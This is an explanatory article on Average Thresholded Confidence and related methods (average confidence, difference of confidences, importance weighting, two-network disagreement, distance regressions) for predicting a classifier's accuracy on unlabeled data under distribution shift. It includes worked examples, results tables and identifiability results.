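# Average thresholded confidence: predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data

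## Predicting accuracy without labels, and how it was done before 2022

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates how accurate a trained classifier is on new, unlabeled data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or product reviews, into a fixed set of classes, and most modern ones output a probability for each class. ATC estimates accuracy as the share of new predictions whose score is above a threshold, which is set using older, labeled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method while several other groups were working on the same problem with different tools.

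### The problem

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an X-ray classifier that moves to a new hospital. Its developers have source data, which are X-rays with diagnoses from the hospital where they built it. They kept some of these out of training as a validation set, on which they can count the classifier's correct answers. The new hospital has target data, which are thousands of its own X-rays without diagnoses. It wants to know what share of these the classifier gets right without being retrained.

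Paying radiologists to label a few hundred target images would give an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on them, but it would be expensive, and the estimate would become outdated if the hospital's patients or machines kept changing. Reporting the source accuracy costs nothing, but it tends to be too high because accuracy usually falls when the data changes. The methods below are attempts to get a better estimate without paying for labels.

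For an input x with K possible classes, the classifier outputs K probabilities that sum to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability. Accuracy on a dataset is the share of inputs whose predicted class matches the true label. To compare accuracy estimators, researchers take labeled target datasets, withhold the labels from the estimators, and use them only for scoring. The usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. If an estimator gives 80% and 70% for two datasets whose true accuracies are 75% and 72%, its MAE is 3.5 points.

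### Confidence and calibration

The obvious place to look for a substitute for labels is the confidence, and it would be a perfect substitute if it meant what it appears to mean. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence equals its chance of being right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, to use the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 should be correct. In symbols:

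P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Calibration depends on both the classifier and the data distribution. The same network can be well calibrated on one hospital's X-rays and badly calibrated on another's.

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated even on data from the distribution they were trained on. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much more overconfident. Part of their explanation is that a large network can keep lowering its training loss after it classifies nearly every training example correctly, by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. They measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages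 the gap between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

Their favored repair is temperature scaling. A classification network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single positive number T before the softmax, an operation that *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) writes as z ↦ z/T. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so the prediction does too, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the procedure doesn't change accuracy. Practitioners choose T by maximizing the likelihood of the labels in held-out source data.

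Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. A temperature fitted to the old hospital's X-rays corrects overconfidence there, but it may not do so at the new hospital. In a large 2019 comparison of calibration methods, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration deteriorates along with accuracy under distribution shift.

### Three ways for the data to change

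Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions of inputs and labels. Researchers name some special cases according to what stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given an input does not. The new hospital might see older patients, but a given X-ray would get the same diagnosis at either hospital. Under label shift, the class proportions change, but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. A hospital that takes many referrals might have pneumonia in 30% of its X-rays, compared with 5% at the original hospital, while the pneumonia cases look the same at both. Under concept shift, the probability of each label given an input changes. If the new hospital's doctors apply a stricter definition of pneumonia, an identical X-ray can have a different correct label.

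These distinctions matter because each one licenses a different calculation. Under covariate shift, target accuracy equals a weighted average of correctness over the source data, where each source example x gets the weight

(probability of x in the target) / (probability of x in the source)

provided that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. Under label shift the same trick works with the ratio of class probabilities in place of the ratio of input probabilities. The class proportions of the target are unknown, but there are methods for recovering them from the classifier's outputs. Pure concept shift permits no such calculation. If the images are the same as before and only the correct answers have changed, unlabeled images contain no trace of the change.

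### Estimators that use the confidence

Average confidence (AC) takes the probabilities at face value:

estimated target accuracy = mean confidence on the target data

Average confidence (AC) gives the right accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the target data, because confidence then matches the chance of being correct, and the average of that chance is the accuracy. Calibration on the source data isn't enough. AC can also be right without calibration if overconfidence in some predictions cancels underconfidence in others, but networks under shift are mostly overconfident, so this can't be relied on.

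Suppose, with invented numbers, that the X-ray classifier is right on 90% of the source validation set, with a mean confidence of 95% there and 85% on the new hospital's images. AC gives an estimate of 85%. But a classifier that was overconfident by 5 points at home is probably still overconfident away from home, and difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the excess:

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy + mean target confidence − mean source confidence

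In this example, the estimate is 90 + 85 − 95 = 80%. Garg and colleagues print source error as the first term, which mixes two scales; the formula works with source accuracy. DoC is right when the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is the same on source and target. This is a weaker condition than calibration, because the gap need not be zero. Temperature scaling therefore removes most of the difference between DoC and AC, since DoC equals AC once mean confidence matches accuracy on the source data.

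Importance re-weighting starts from the covariate-shift calculation above. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) explains why it works badly when applied directly to images. The method requires estimating the ratio of two probabilities for each image, and with thousands of pixels per image the estimates are so noisy that a handful of examples can end up with most of the weight. Also, if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, no weighting of source examples can represent them. The paper illustrates this with a feature that has no bearing on accuracy but takes entirely different values in source and target. A hospital's stamp in the corner of every X-ray would be such a feature. No image from the old hospital carries the new hospital's stamp, so every source image gets weight zero and the estimated accuracy is zero, although the stamp has nothing to do with pneumonia.

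Chen and colleagues compare the datasets along a few chosen axes instead of using the raw input. Users write "slicing functions", small yes-or-no rules that capture how they think the data has changed. For movie or product reviews, one rule might check for the word "not". The weights then depend only on how common each combination of answers is in the source and target data. How much this helps depends on how well the user knows what changed. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the error to shifts that the rules miss, which more data does not correct.

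Without such knowledge, one can slice by confidence. This is the version that Garg and colleagues use, with ten bins of equal width. The weighted average then simplifies to

estimated target accuracy = sum over bins of (share of target predictions in the bin × source accuracy in the bin)

Suppose 74% of the source predictions have confidence above 0.9, and 97% of those are correct, while 70% of the rest are correct. This gives the source accuracy of 90%. If only half of the target predictions have confidence above 0.9, the estimate is 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 70, or 83.5%. The method doesn't assume that a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct, so miscalibration on the source is not in itself a problem. It does assume that predictions in the same confidence bin are equally accurate on the source and the target, and that the source has examples in every bin that contains target predictions.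 Neither covariate shift nor label shift guarantees this equal accuracy. The new hospital's X-rays in a given bin may be harder to classify, or may include more of a disease that the classifier tends to miss.

So the predicted accuracy of the same classifier on the same images is 85%, 80% or 83.5%, depending on how one assumes confidence relates to accuracy on unlabeled data. One cannot tell from the target data which assumption is true.

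### Two networks that disagree

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found an estimator that doesn't look at confidence at all. Train the same architecture twice on the same training data, changing only the random seed. Run both networks on the target data, and then:

estimated target accuracy = share of target inputs on which the two networks predict the same class

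It is surprising that this works, because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely separate mistakes and disagree on 20%. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported in 2020 that when networks have separate training sets, their disagreement rate is very close to their error rate. Jiang and colleagues got nearly the same result with one shared training set, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. The true error in their experiments was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so the method somewhat overestimates accuracy.

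Their explanation relies on calibration. Suppose the network is trained many times, and 90% of the runs call a certain kind of X-ray healthy while 10% call it pneumonia. Two runs picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the collection of runs (the ensemble) is calibrated, such X-rays are healthy 90% of the time. A random run is then wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18. Jiang and colleagues prove in general that if the ensemble is calibrated on a distribution for all classes, not just the top one, expected disagreement equals expected error on that distribution.

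The proof also covers shifted data, but only if the ensemble is calibrated on that data. To see how often that happens, Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a benchmark with photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Networks pre-trained on a larger image collection roughly satisfied the equality for every pairing of source and target except photo to cartoon, photo to sketch and sketch to photo.

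Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular. Knowing whether to trust disagreement on a new dataset requires knowing whether the ensemble is calibrated on it, and checking that takes labels. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a preprint of the critique. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles are worse calibrated where their members disagree more, even on data from the training distribution. The assumption therefore fails when disagreement is high, which is when a user most wants a warning. I think the critique's most illuminating point is that expected disagreement is just the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities imply. Two-model disagreement is thus closely related to average confidence, but requires a second training run to get better probabilities.

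### Confidence against distance

Guillory and colleagues compared the confidence-based estimators with an older approach, which is to measure how far the target data lies from the source data and use examples to learn how much accuracy drops at a given distance. For each of twelve image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they fitted a linear regression from distance to loss of accuracy. The regression requires labeled examples of shifted data, which they made by corrupting ImageNet pictures with noise, weather effects and digital artifacts, since a corrupted picture keeps its label.

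The test data came in three groups. The first contained images with other types of corruption, mostly blurs. The second contained six natural shifts, which come from differences in how people collected the images: three re-collected versions of the ImageNet test set, and one set each of video frames, sketches, and artistic renditions. The third was ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs that its makers selected because an ImageNet classifier misclassified them.

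The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the network's internal features, while maximum mean discrepancy, as used here, compares only the means. A third measure was how well a linear classifier can tell source from target images, and a fourth used the network's features to predict an image's rotation. Guillory and colleagues also fed the difference of confidences into the same kind of regression, so it appears twice in the results. They call the version with regression DoC and the plain formula DoC-Feat.

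| Estimator (MAE in percentage points) | Other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unchanged | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences, plain | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Difference of confidences, regression | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| Fréchet distance, regression | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, regression | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
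| Separability of source and target, regression | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Rotation prediction, regression | 9.4 | 11.5 | 66.5 |

Most of the distances did well on unfamiliar corruptions, and the Fréchet distance tied for best. But all of them did worse on natural shifts than average confidence, which uses no regression and no labeled examples of shift. Testing only on corruptions would have led to the opposite conclusion. The networks also had no temperature scaling, so average confidence did better even with its overconfidence uncorrected. (The paper's main text gives average confidence 9.2 points on natural shifts and its full results give 8.7, but the ranking is the same either way.)

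The regression on the difference of confidences cut the average natural-shift error to 5.0 points, but it made the estimates worse on two kinds of blur and didn't help a network already trained with heavy image corruption. Errors also varied widely among the natural shifts. Average confidence was within 5 points on the video frames and on one of the re-collected test sets, but it was much further off on sketches and renditions, where it nearly always overestimated accuracy. Three of the six natural datasets are versions of the same re-collection, so the natural-shift average is weighted toward ordinary photographs. No method worked on ImageNet-A, where the best error was 29.2 points even after Guillory and colleagues refitted the regression on natural shifts.

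Distance can fail where confidence works because it measures how different the data is, and different data can be easier to classify. Deng and Zheng (2020) had already found a clear case in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*. They generated 3,000 synthetic datasets of digits and 1,600 of photographs by replacing backgrounds and transforming images, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the Fréchet distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. A linear regression on that relationship then predicted 79.8% accuracy on a set of Caltech photographs, where the true accuracy was 93.4%. The Caltech photographs have plain backgrounds, which make them easy to classify but also put them a long way from the cluttered scenes in the training data.

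### Counting confident predictions

Deng and Zheng also tried something cruder, mostly as a foil for their regressions. Pick a cut-off, treat every prediction with confidence above it as correct, and count:

estimated target accuracy = share of target predictions with confidence above the cut-off

This is false for individual predictions, since some confident ones are wrong and some unconfident ones are right, but only the total matters here. They tried cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with two classifiers. One was trained on handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on two other digit sets, SVHN (house numbers) and USPS (postal codes). The other sorted photographs into 12 classes and was tested on images from three other collections.

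| Target data | True accuracy (%) | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN digits | 25.5 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| USPS digits | 64.1 | 43.6 | 37.2 | 32.9 |
| Pascal photographs | 86.1 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4 | 93.3 | 90.8 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8 | 90.2 | 86.5 | 81.3 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the count predicted accuracy on photographs with a root-mean-square error of 1.5 points (this measure is similar to MAE but gives more weight to large misses). That was half the error of a neural network that Deng and Zheng had trained on 1,000 synthetic datasets to do the same job. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 increased the count's error to 7.0 points. On digits, its error was 18.1 points at a cut-off of 0.7 and larger at higher cut-offs, while the neural network's was 1.5.

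For the digit classifier, all three cut-offs are too strict on both datasets, so a cut-off that worked would have to be below 0.7 on each. For the photograph classifier, the best cut-off is close to 0.7 or between 0.7 and 0.8 on all three datasets. Five datasets are very few, but they fit the idea that a good cut-off depends more on the classifier than on the target data. Deng and Zheng did not pursue this idea. They considered it infeasible to select the best cut-off because the target data has no labels to tune it on and keeps changing, and they left this as an interesting problem to solve.

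## The 2022 method: setting a confidence threshold and applying it to new data

Deng and Zheng saw no way to tune their cut-off, because the target data has no labels. Garg and colleagues tune it on the source data, which does have labels, and then keep it fixed. Write s(x) for the score of an input x, P_S for a share of the source validation data and P_T for a share of the target data. The threshold t is the number that satisfies

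P_S[s(x) < t] = P_S[prediction ≠ label]

The right-hand side is the source error, which the developers know. The estimate is then

estimated target error = P_T[s(x) < t]

Accuracy is one minus error, so the estimated target accuracy is the share of target predictions that score t or higher. If the X-ray classifier is wrong on 10% of its validation images, t is set so that 10% of those images score below it. If 22% of the new hospital's images score below t, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.

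The score can be the confidence, in the version called ATC-MC (for maximum confidence), or the negative entropy of the output probabilities, in ATC-NE. The examples use confidence until the two are compared.

The method needs no extra training or second network. Once the developers have found t, they can send that one number to the new hospital with the classifier, and the hospital needs none of the original X-rays.

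Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, show how ATC relates to average confidence (AC). AC averages the confidences as they are, while ATC first replaces each one with 1 if it is above the threshold t and 0 if it is not. They define t as the threshold that minimizes the gap between the share of confidences above it and the source accuracy, a gap that can't always be zero with a finite validation set.

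### Finding the threshold

Take ten validation predictions, sorted by confidence:

0.52 (wrong), 0.58, 0.63 (wrong), 0.71, 0.80, 0.85 (wrong), 0.91, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99

Seven of the ten predictions are correct, so the source accuracy is 70%. To choose a threshold, Garg and colleagues' published code counts missed errors, which are wrong predictions at or above the threshold, and false alarms, which are correct predictions below it. The search starts with a threshold below every score, where there are three missed errors and no false alarms. The code then raises the threshold through the sorted scores. Each wrong prediction that falls below the threshold removes a missed error, and each correct one adds a false alarm. The code keeps the threshold where the two counts are closest.

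| Last score moved below the threshold | Prediction | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 3 |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 0 | 2 |
| 0.58 | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| 0.63 | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | Correct | 2 | 1 |

The counts are equal when 0.52, 0.58 and 0.63 are below the threshold, so t can be set at 0.71. This threshold gives one false alarm, the correct prediction at 0.58, and one missed error, the wrong prediction at 0.85.

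Balancing these counts is the same as solving the first equation. The predictions below t consist of the errors that the threshold catches and the false alarms:

number below t = errors − missed errors + false alarms

This equals the number of errors exactly when false alarms and missed errors are equal.

The table also shows that every step changes the difference between the two counts by one, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The counts therefore become equal after as many steps as there are errors. With three errors, the three lowest scores go below the threshold, whichever predictions were wrong. If the errors had been at 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99, t would still be 0.71. The labels affect the threshold only through the source accuracy, so a practitioner could skip the sweep and read t off the sorted list.

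### Applying it to the target

Now suppose the classifier gives these confidences on ten target inputs:

0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.69, 0.74, 0.82, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98

Five of the ten confidences are at or above 0.71, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. The mean confidence is 0.739, so AC estimates 73.9%. On the validation data, AC would have given 79%, which is 9 points above the true accuracy of 70%. Difference of confidences subtracts those 9 points from 73.9% and estimates 64.9%.

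ATC changes more than the other two here because several target confidences have fallen just below the threshold. A prediction that drops from 0.72 to 0.69 lowers AC's total by 0.03 and ATC's by 1. A drop from 0.99 to 0.75 doesn't affect ATC, because both values are above the threshold.

Ten validation points are too few for a stable threshold, though. Any t above 0.63 and no higher than 0.71 puts the same three validation predictions below it, but two of the target confidences, 0.66 and 0.69, fall in that range. With t = 0.65 the estimate would be 70% instead of 50%, and the validation data doesn't favor either threshold.

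The published code also treats a score exactly equal to the threshold inconsistently. During its sweep, it counts the current score as below the threshold. It then returns that score as t, but its final step counts scores equal to t as above. On the ten validation points, the code returns 0.63, not 0.71.

| Rule | Threshold | Validation accuracy it reproduces | Target estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
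| Count scores ≥ t, as in the equations | 0.71 | 70% | 50% |
| Count scores > t, as Li and colleagues do | 0.63 | 70% | 70% |
| Published code: sweep to 0.63, then count scores ≥ t | 0.63 | 80% | 70% |

The mismatch in the code amounts to one validation prediction, which is 10 percentage points here but would be 0.01 points with 10,000 validation images. Returning the next higher score as the threshold would remove the mismatch.

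Tied scores can cause a larger discrepancy. Garg and colleagues assume that no two examples have the same score, but this can fail for very confident networks, because computers round probabilities close enough to 1 to exactly 1. Suppose 80% of the validation predictions have a confidence of exactly 1 and the accuracy is 70%. No threshold can have exactly 30% of the predictions below it. The closest threshold has the other 20% below it, which gives an estimated accuracy of 80%.

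Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, discuss the same problem for selective classifiers, which make no prediction when their score is below a threshold. They recommend storing scores at higher precision or adding tiny random noise to break ties. Higher precision is better for ATC if the original logits are available, because it recovers real differences between examples, while noise orders tied examples at random.

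### Only the ranking matters

ATC depends only on the order of the confidences, while AC averages their values. Squaring every confidence in the example keeps them in the same order and changes the threshold to 0.71², or about 0.504. The same three validation predictions are below the threshold and the same five target predictions are at or above it, so ATC still gives 50%. AC drops from 73.9% to 57.2%.

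*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that if two scores rank all outputs in the same order, ties included, ATC gives the same estimate with either one. In the proof, the threshold is always the score of some source example. Because the two rankings match, that example is the same for both scores, and so are the target predictions that rank below it.

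This removes one of AC's main weaknesses. A network can be badly overconfident on its source data without harming ATC, as long as the overconfidence doesn't change the order of the predictions. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise describe ATC as less sensitive than AC to errors in the absolute scale of confidence, but they add that it still requires the relationship between scores and errors to stay stable from validation to deployment.

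The invariance holds only when the same transformation applies to both datasets. Suppose the shift inflates the target confidences, replacing each with its square root, and leaves the validation confidences unchanged. The target predictions keep the same order, but nine of the ten are now above 0.71, so ATC's estimate rises from 50% to 90%. AC's estimate rises from 73.9% to 85.5%. Although overconfidence shared by the source and target doesn't affect ATC's estimate, overconfidence that appears only on the target can change it more than it changes AC's.

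### What temperature scaling can change

With two classes, the confidence after temperature scaling with a temperature of T is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the gap between the larger and the smaller logit. For any positive T, a larger gap means a higher confidence. Changing T therefore changes the confidences but never their order. It follows that temperature scaling cannot change ATC's estimate for a two-class problem. The numerical value of t moves, and every target score moves with it. AC's estimate does change, which is the purpose of calibrating before using AC.

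With three or more classes the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot write the confidence as

confidence = 1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of e^(−d_j/T))

where d_j is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. The confidence now depends on several gaps, and two inputs with different patterns of gaps respond differently to T. They give this example with three classes:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
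|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the first row, the other two classes are moderately far behind the top one, and raising the temperature gives both noticeably more weight. In the second row, one class is already almost level with the top one and has little weight left to gain. The first input therefore loses more confidence than the second, and their order by confidence reverses.

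If the first row is the source example that sets the threshold and the second row is a target input, ATC counts the target prediction as wrong at T = 1 and correct at T = 3. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which changing the temperature changes the ranking of three images from A, B, C at the original temperature to B, A, C at 0.3 and A, C, B at 3.

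Rabanser and Papernot's claim that such swaps are rare seems too strong. They reason that two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but a pair swaps if its crossing point is anywhere between 1 and the fitted temperature, and a large dataset contains many pairs. Most swaps don't affect ATC, however, because it changes only when a target prediction crosses the threshold example. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100 are consistent with a small effect. Temperature scaling clearly improved calibration there but barely improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The 2022 experiments measured the effect on ATC itself.

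### Maximum confidence or negative entropy

The confidence looks only at the largest of the K output probabilities. The negative entropy uses all of them:

negative entropy = p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K

Negative entropy is highest, at 0, when one class has all the probability, and lowest, at −log K, when all K classes have equal probability. Maximum confidence is also highest and lowest in these two cases.

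With two classes, it makes no difference whether the score is confidence or negative entropy. The second probability is one minus the first, so negative entropy increases with confidence, and the two scores rank predictions identically. Maaz and colleagues prove the same for several other scores, including the distance between the output and an even split.

With three classes the rankings can differ:

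| Output probabilities | Confidence | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | −1.04 |
| 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.48 | −0.83 |

Confidence ranks the first output higher, and negative entropy ranks the second higher. The second output gives one class almost no probability, which raises its negative entropy even though the other two classes are about equally likely. Confidence is more directly related to accuracy, which depends on whether the top class is right. But the lower probabilities may carry information about how unfamiliar an input is, and confidence ignores them. No general argument shows which score gives better estimates.

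Maaz and colleagues compared six scores on three text datasets: tweets labeled with one of 6 emotions, tweets labeled with one of 20 emojis, and online banking questions labeled with one of 77 purposes. They fine-tuned a small language model on the first two classes of each dataset, then the first three, and so on up to the full set. For each classifier, they resampled the validation data 1,000 times and averaged the errors of the resulting estimates. With two classes, all six scores gave identical results, as the proof implies.

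With more classes, confidence had the lowest error of the six scores more often than negative entropy did on the two larger datasets. It came first in 7 of 18 comparisons on the emoji data, against 1 for negative entropy, and in 39 of 75 on the banking data, against 4. Neither came first in any of the 4 comparisons on the emotion data. With all classes included, confidence had an average error of 1.33 points on the emotion data, against 1.26 for negative entropy, and 0.91 on the emoji data, against 1.24.

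Maaz and colleagues conclude that confidence and negative entropy differ by around a tenth of a point, and recommend confidence because it is the fastest to compute. But the gaps were much larger in their banking results. With 11 classes, confidence had an average error of 12.26 points and negative entropy 6.83, while with 31 classes the errors were 8.21 and 12.07. Gaps that large in both directions look more like chance, due to the particular classifier and a small dataset, than a real advantage for either score. The comparison also used each dataset's ordinary test split, with no deliberate shift, so it can't show which score works better when the data changes.

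### What the validation data has to supply

The source data used to set t must be held out from training. Large networks fit their training examples almost perfectly, so a threshold set on those examples would reflect a source error near zero and scores much higher than the network produces on new data.

The validation set also needs to contain enough errors. A classifier with a true error of 1% will make about 10 errors on 1,000 validation points, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the threshold may end up at the 7th or 13th lowest score by chance. This matters little on fresh source data. Rabanser and Papernot give the typical deviation in the share of accepted predictions as √(c(1 − c)/m), up to a constant, for a target share c and m validation points. With c = 0.99 and m = 1,000, the formula gives 0.3 percentage points.

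The same uncertainty can cause a larger error in the accuracy estimate on shifted data. In a hypothetical case, the 7th lowest validation score is 0.55 and the 13th lowest is 0.62. If 4% of the target predictions are below 0.55 and 9% are below 0.62, the estimated accuracy could be 96% or 91%, depending on which validation images the developers collected. An accurate classifier therefore needs a larger validation set than an inaccurate one. A classifier with a 1% error rate needs 10,000 validation points to produce about 100 errors.

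The resampling by Maaz and colleagues shows this noise, since they varied only the validation sample and kept the network and test data fixed. For ATC with confidence on all six emotions, 95% of the resamples had errors between 0.30 and 2.85 points. For the first two classes of the banking data, the range was 1.25 to 22.5 points. They suggest averaging the estimate over many resamples to reduce the random error. This takes little compute, but they report the average error of single estimates, not the error of an averaged estimate, so their figures don't show how much averaging helps. Resampling also can't add classification errors that the original validation set lacks.

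Li and colleagues use a separate threshold for each predicted class, which makes the shortage of validation examples worse because each class needs its own. For rare classes, they offer the option of pooling several classes under one threshold.

If the classifier makes no errors on the validation set, any threshold t up to the lowest validation score satisfies the first equation. The published code starts with t = 0 and changes it only when a step brings the two counts closer together. With no errors, the counts start equal, so t stays at 0. If the score is confidence, every prediction on every target is above 0 and the estimated accuracy is always 100%. If the score is negative entropy, which is never positive, almost every prediction is below 0 and the estimated accuracy is close to 0%, because only outputs whose entropy rounds to zero count as correct. Both estimates are meaningless, so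 users should check for this case before running the code.

Temperature scaling fails in the same situation. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that when the calibration set contains no errors, the fit keeps improving as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every confidence toward 1. They think the more realistic cause is too small a calibration set, and suggest forbidding any temperature that makes the classifier more confident than it was. ATC has no equally simple safeguard. Setting t to the lowest validation score is the strictest choice the equation allows, but it depends on a single example.

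### A total, not a list of errors

The method can estimate accuracy correctly even when some predictions fall on the wrong side of the threshold. In the ten-point example, the prediction at 0.58 is correct but falls below the threshold, and the one at 0.85 is wrong but falls above it. These two mistakes cancel, so the total is right. Garg and colleagues consider it unrealistic to judge individual examples correctly, and their method requires only that false alarms and missed errors balance.

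ATC's accuracy estimate can be right even when the threshold does little to identify which predictions are wrong. Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy, but its scores are random numbers unrelated to whether it is correct. On 1,000 source predictions, ATC sets the threshold so that the 100 lowest scores fall below it. About 90 of those 100 predictions are correct, and about 90 of the 100 errors are above the threshold, but the estimate is still 90%. A hospital that sent the 100 lowest-scoring X-rays to a radiologist for review would find about 10 of the errors, the same as if it had picked 100 X-rays at random.

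Real confidences are more informative than random scores, and a low one often justifies a second look. But an accurate ATC estimate is not evidence that the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones. On source data, the estimate matches the known accuracy because the threshold is chosen to make it match. On target data, the estimate is too high if missed errors outnumber false alarms, and too low if the reverse is true. If the classifier's accuracy fell to 60% at a new hospital, random scores would still give an estimate of about 90%, because they would not fall with the accuracy.

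## What the 2022 theory proves: when the estimate is right and why it cannot always be

Random scores are an extreme case, and a better score would reflect at least part of a fall in accuracy. But no score or other calculation on unlabeled data can reflect the whole fall under every possible shift. Garg and colleagues prove this before they introduce their method.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

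A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Suppose an accuracy estimator has unlimited labeled source data and unlimited unlabeled target data, so it knows both distributions exactly. Garg and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if the data and the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine P_T(label | x), the probability of each label given each target input.

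One direction is easy. Anyone who knows these probabilities can calculate the accuracy of any classifier:

target accuracy = average over target inputs x of P_T(label = predicted class | x)

For the other direction, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities, A and B, both fit the data and the assumptions. A classifier can then predict, for each input, the class whose probability is higher under A than under B by the largest margin. The probabilities sum to 1 under both A and B, so this margin is never negative, and it is positive wherever A and B differ. For example, if a type of X-ray has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia under A and 40% under B, the classifier predicts pneumonia and is right 30 percentage points more often under A. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher under A than under B. But the labeled source data and the unlabeled target data are identical in the two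 cases, so any estimator gives the same estimate in both, and that estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

It follows directly (Corollary 1) that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In its simplest form, the reason is that target examples may have any label (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*). More unlabeled data doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a parallel result for classifiers that output a set of candidate classes, which should include the true class at a stated rate. Even with unlimited unlabeled target data, no label-free method can guarantee useful sets if the way target labels depend on the inputs is unrestricted. Assuming covariate shift or label shift removes this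 obstacle.

### The same data, two different errors

Garg and colleagues illustrate the proposition with an input that is a single number. It follows a normal distribution centered at −1 in class 0 and at 1 in class 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The two classes are equally common in the source. In the target, the inputs follow a mixture of the same two distributions, with 80% from the one centered at −1 and 20% from the one centered at 1.

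Under label shift, low inputs are more common because class 0 now makes up 80% of the data. Under covariate shift, they are more common for some other reason, and each input keeps the label probabilities it had in the source. For example, an input of 0 is equally far from both centers, so in the source it is equally likely to belong to either class. That stays true under covariate shift, but under label shift the input now has an 80% chance of being class 0.

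If a classifier always predicts class 0, its target error is the share of class 1, which is 20% under label shift and about 33% under covariate shift. To be right in both cases, ATC, average confidence (AC) or any other estimator would have to produce two different numbers from the same data.

Garg and colleagues go too far when they state that the two errors differ for every classifier. A classifier that predicts class 1 for positive inputs and class 0 for negative ones has an error of 15.9% under both readings, because the two curves mirror each other around zero. The proposition still holds, since it is about arbitrary classifiers, but this example shows that a particular classifier's accuracy can be identifiable even when the labels aren't.

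### Assumptions that make accuracy identifiable

Covariate shift fixes the target labels by carrying P(label | x) over from the source. As Lu and colleagues note, this gives little information about inputs that never occur in the source. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes an assumption that lets both the inputs and the class proportions change. Under this "sparse joint shift", the labels and a few features change together, while the remaining features keep the same distribution given the labels and those few features. At the new hospital, patients might be older and pneumonia more common, while the X-rays look the same for any given age and diagnosis. The target distribution is then identifiable, provided that the X-rays differ enough between the combinations of age and diagnosis. If all the features may change, the assumption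 no longer restricts anything and the target distribution is no longer identifiable.

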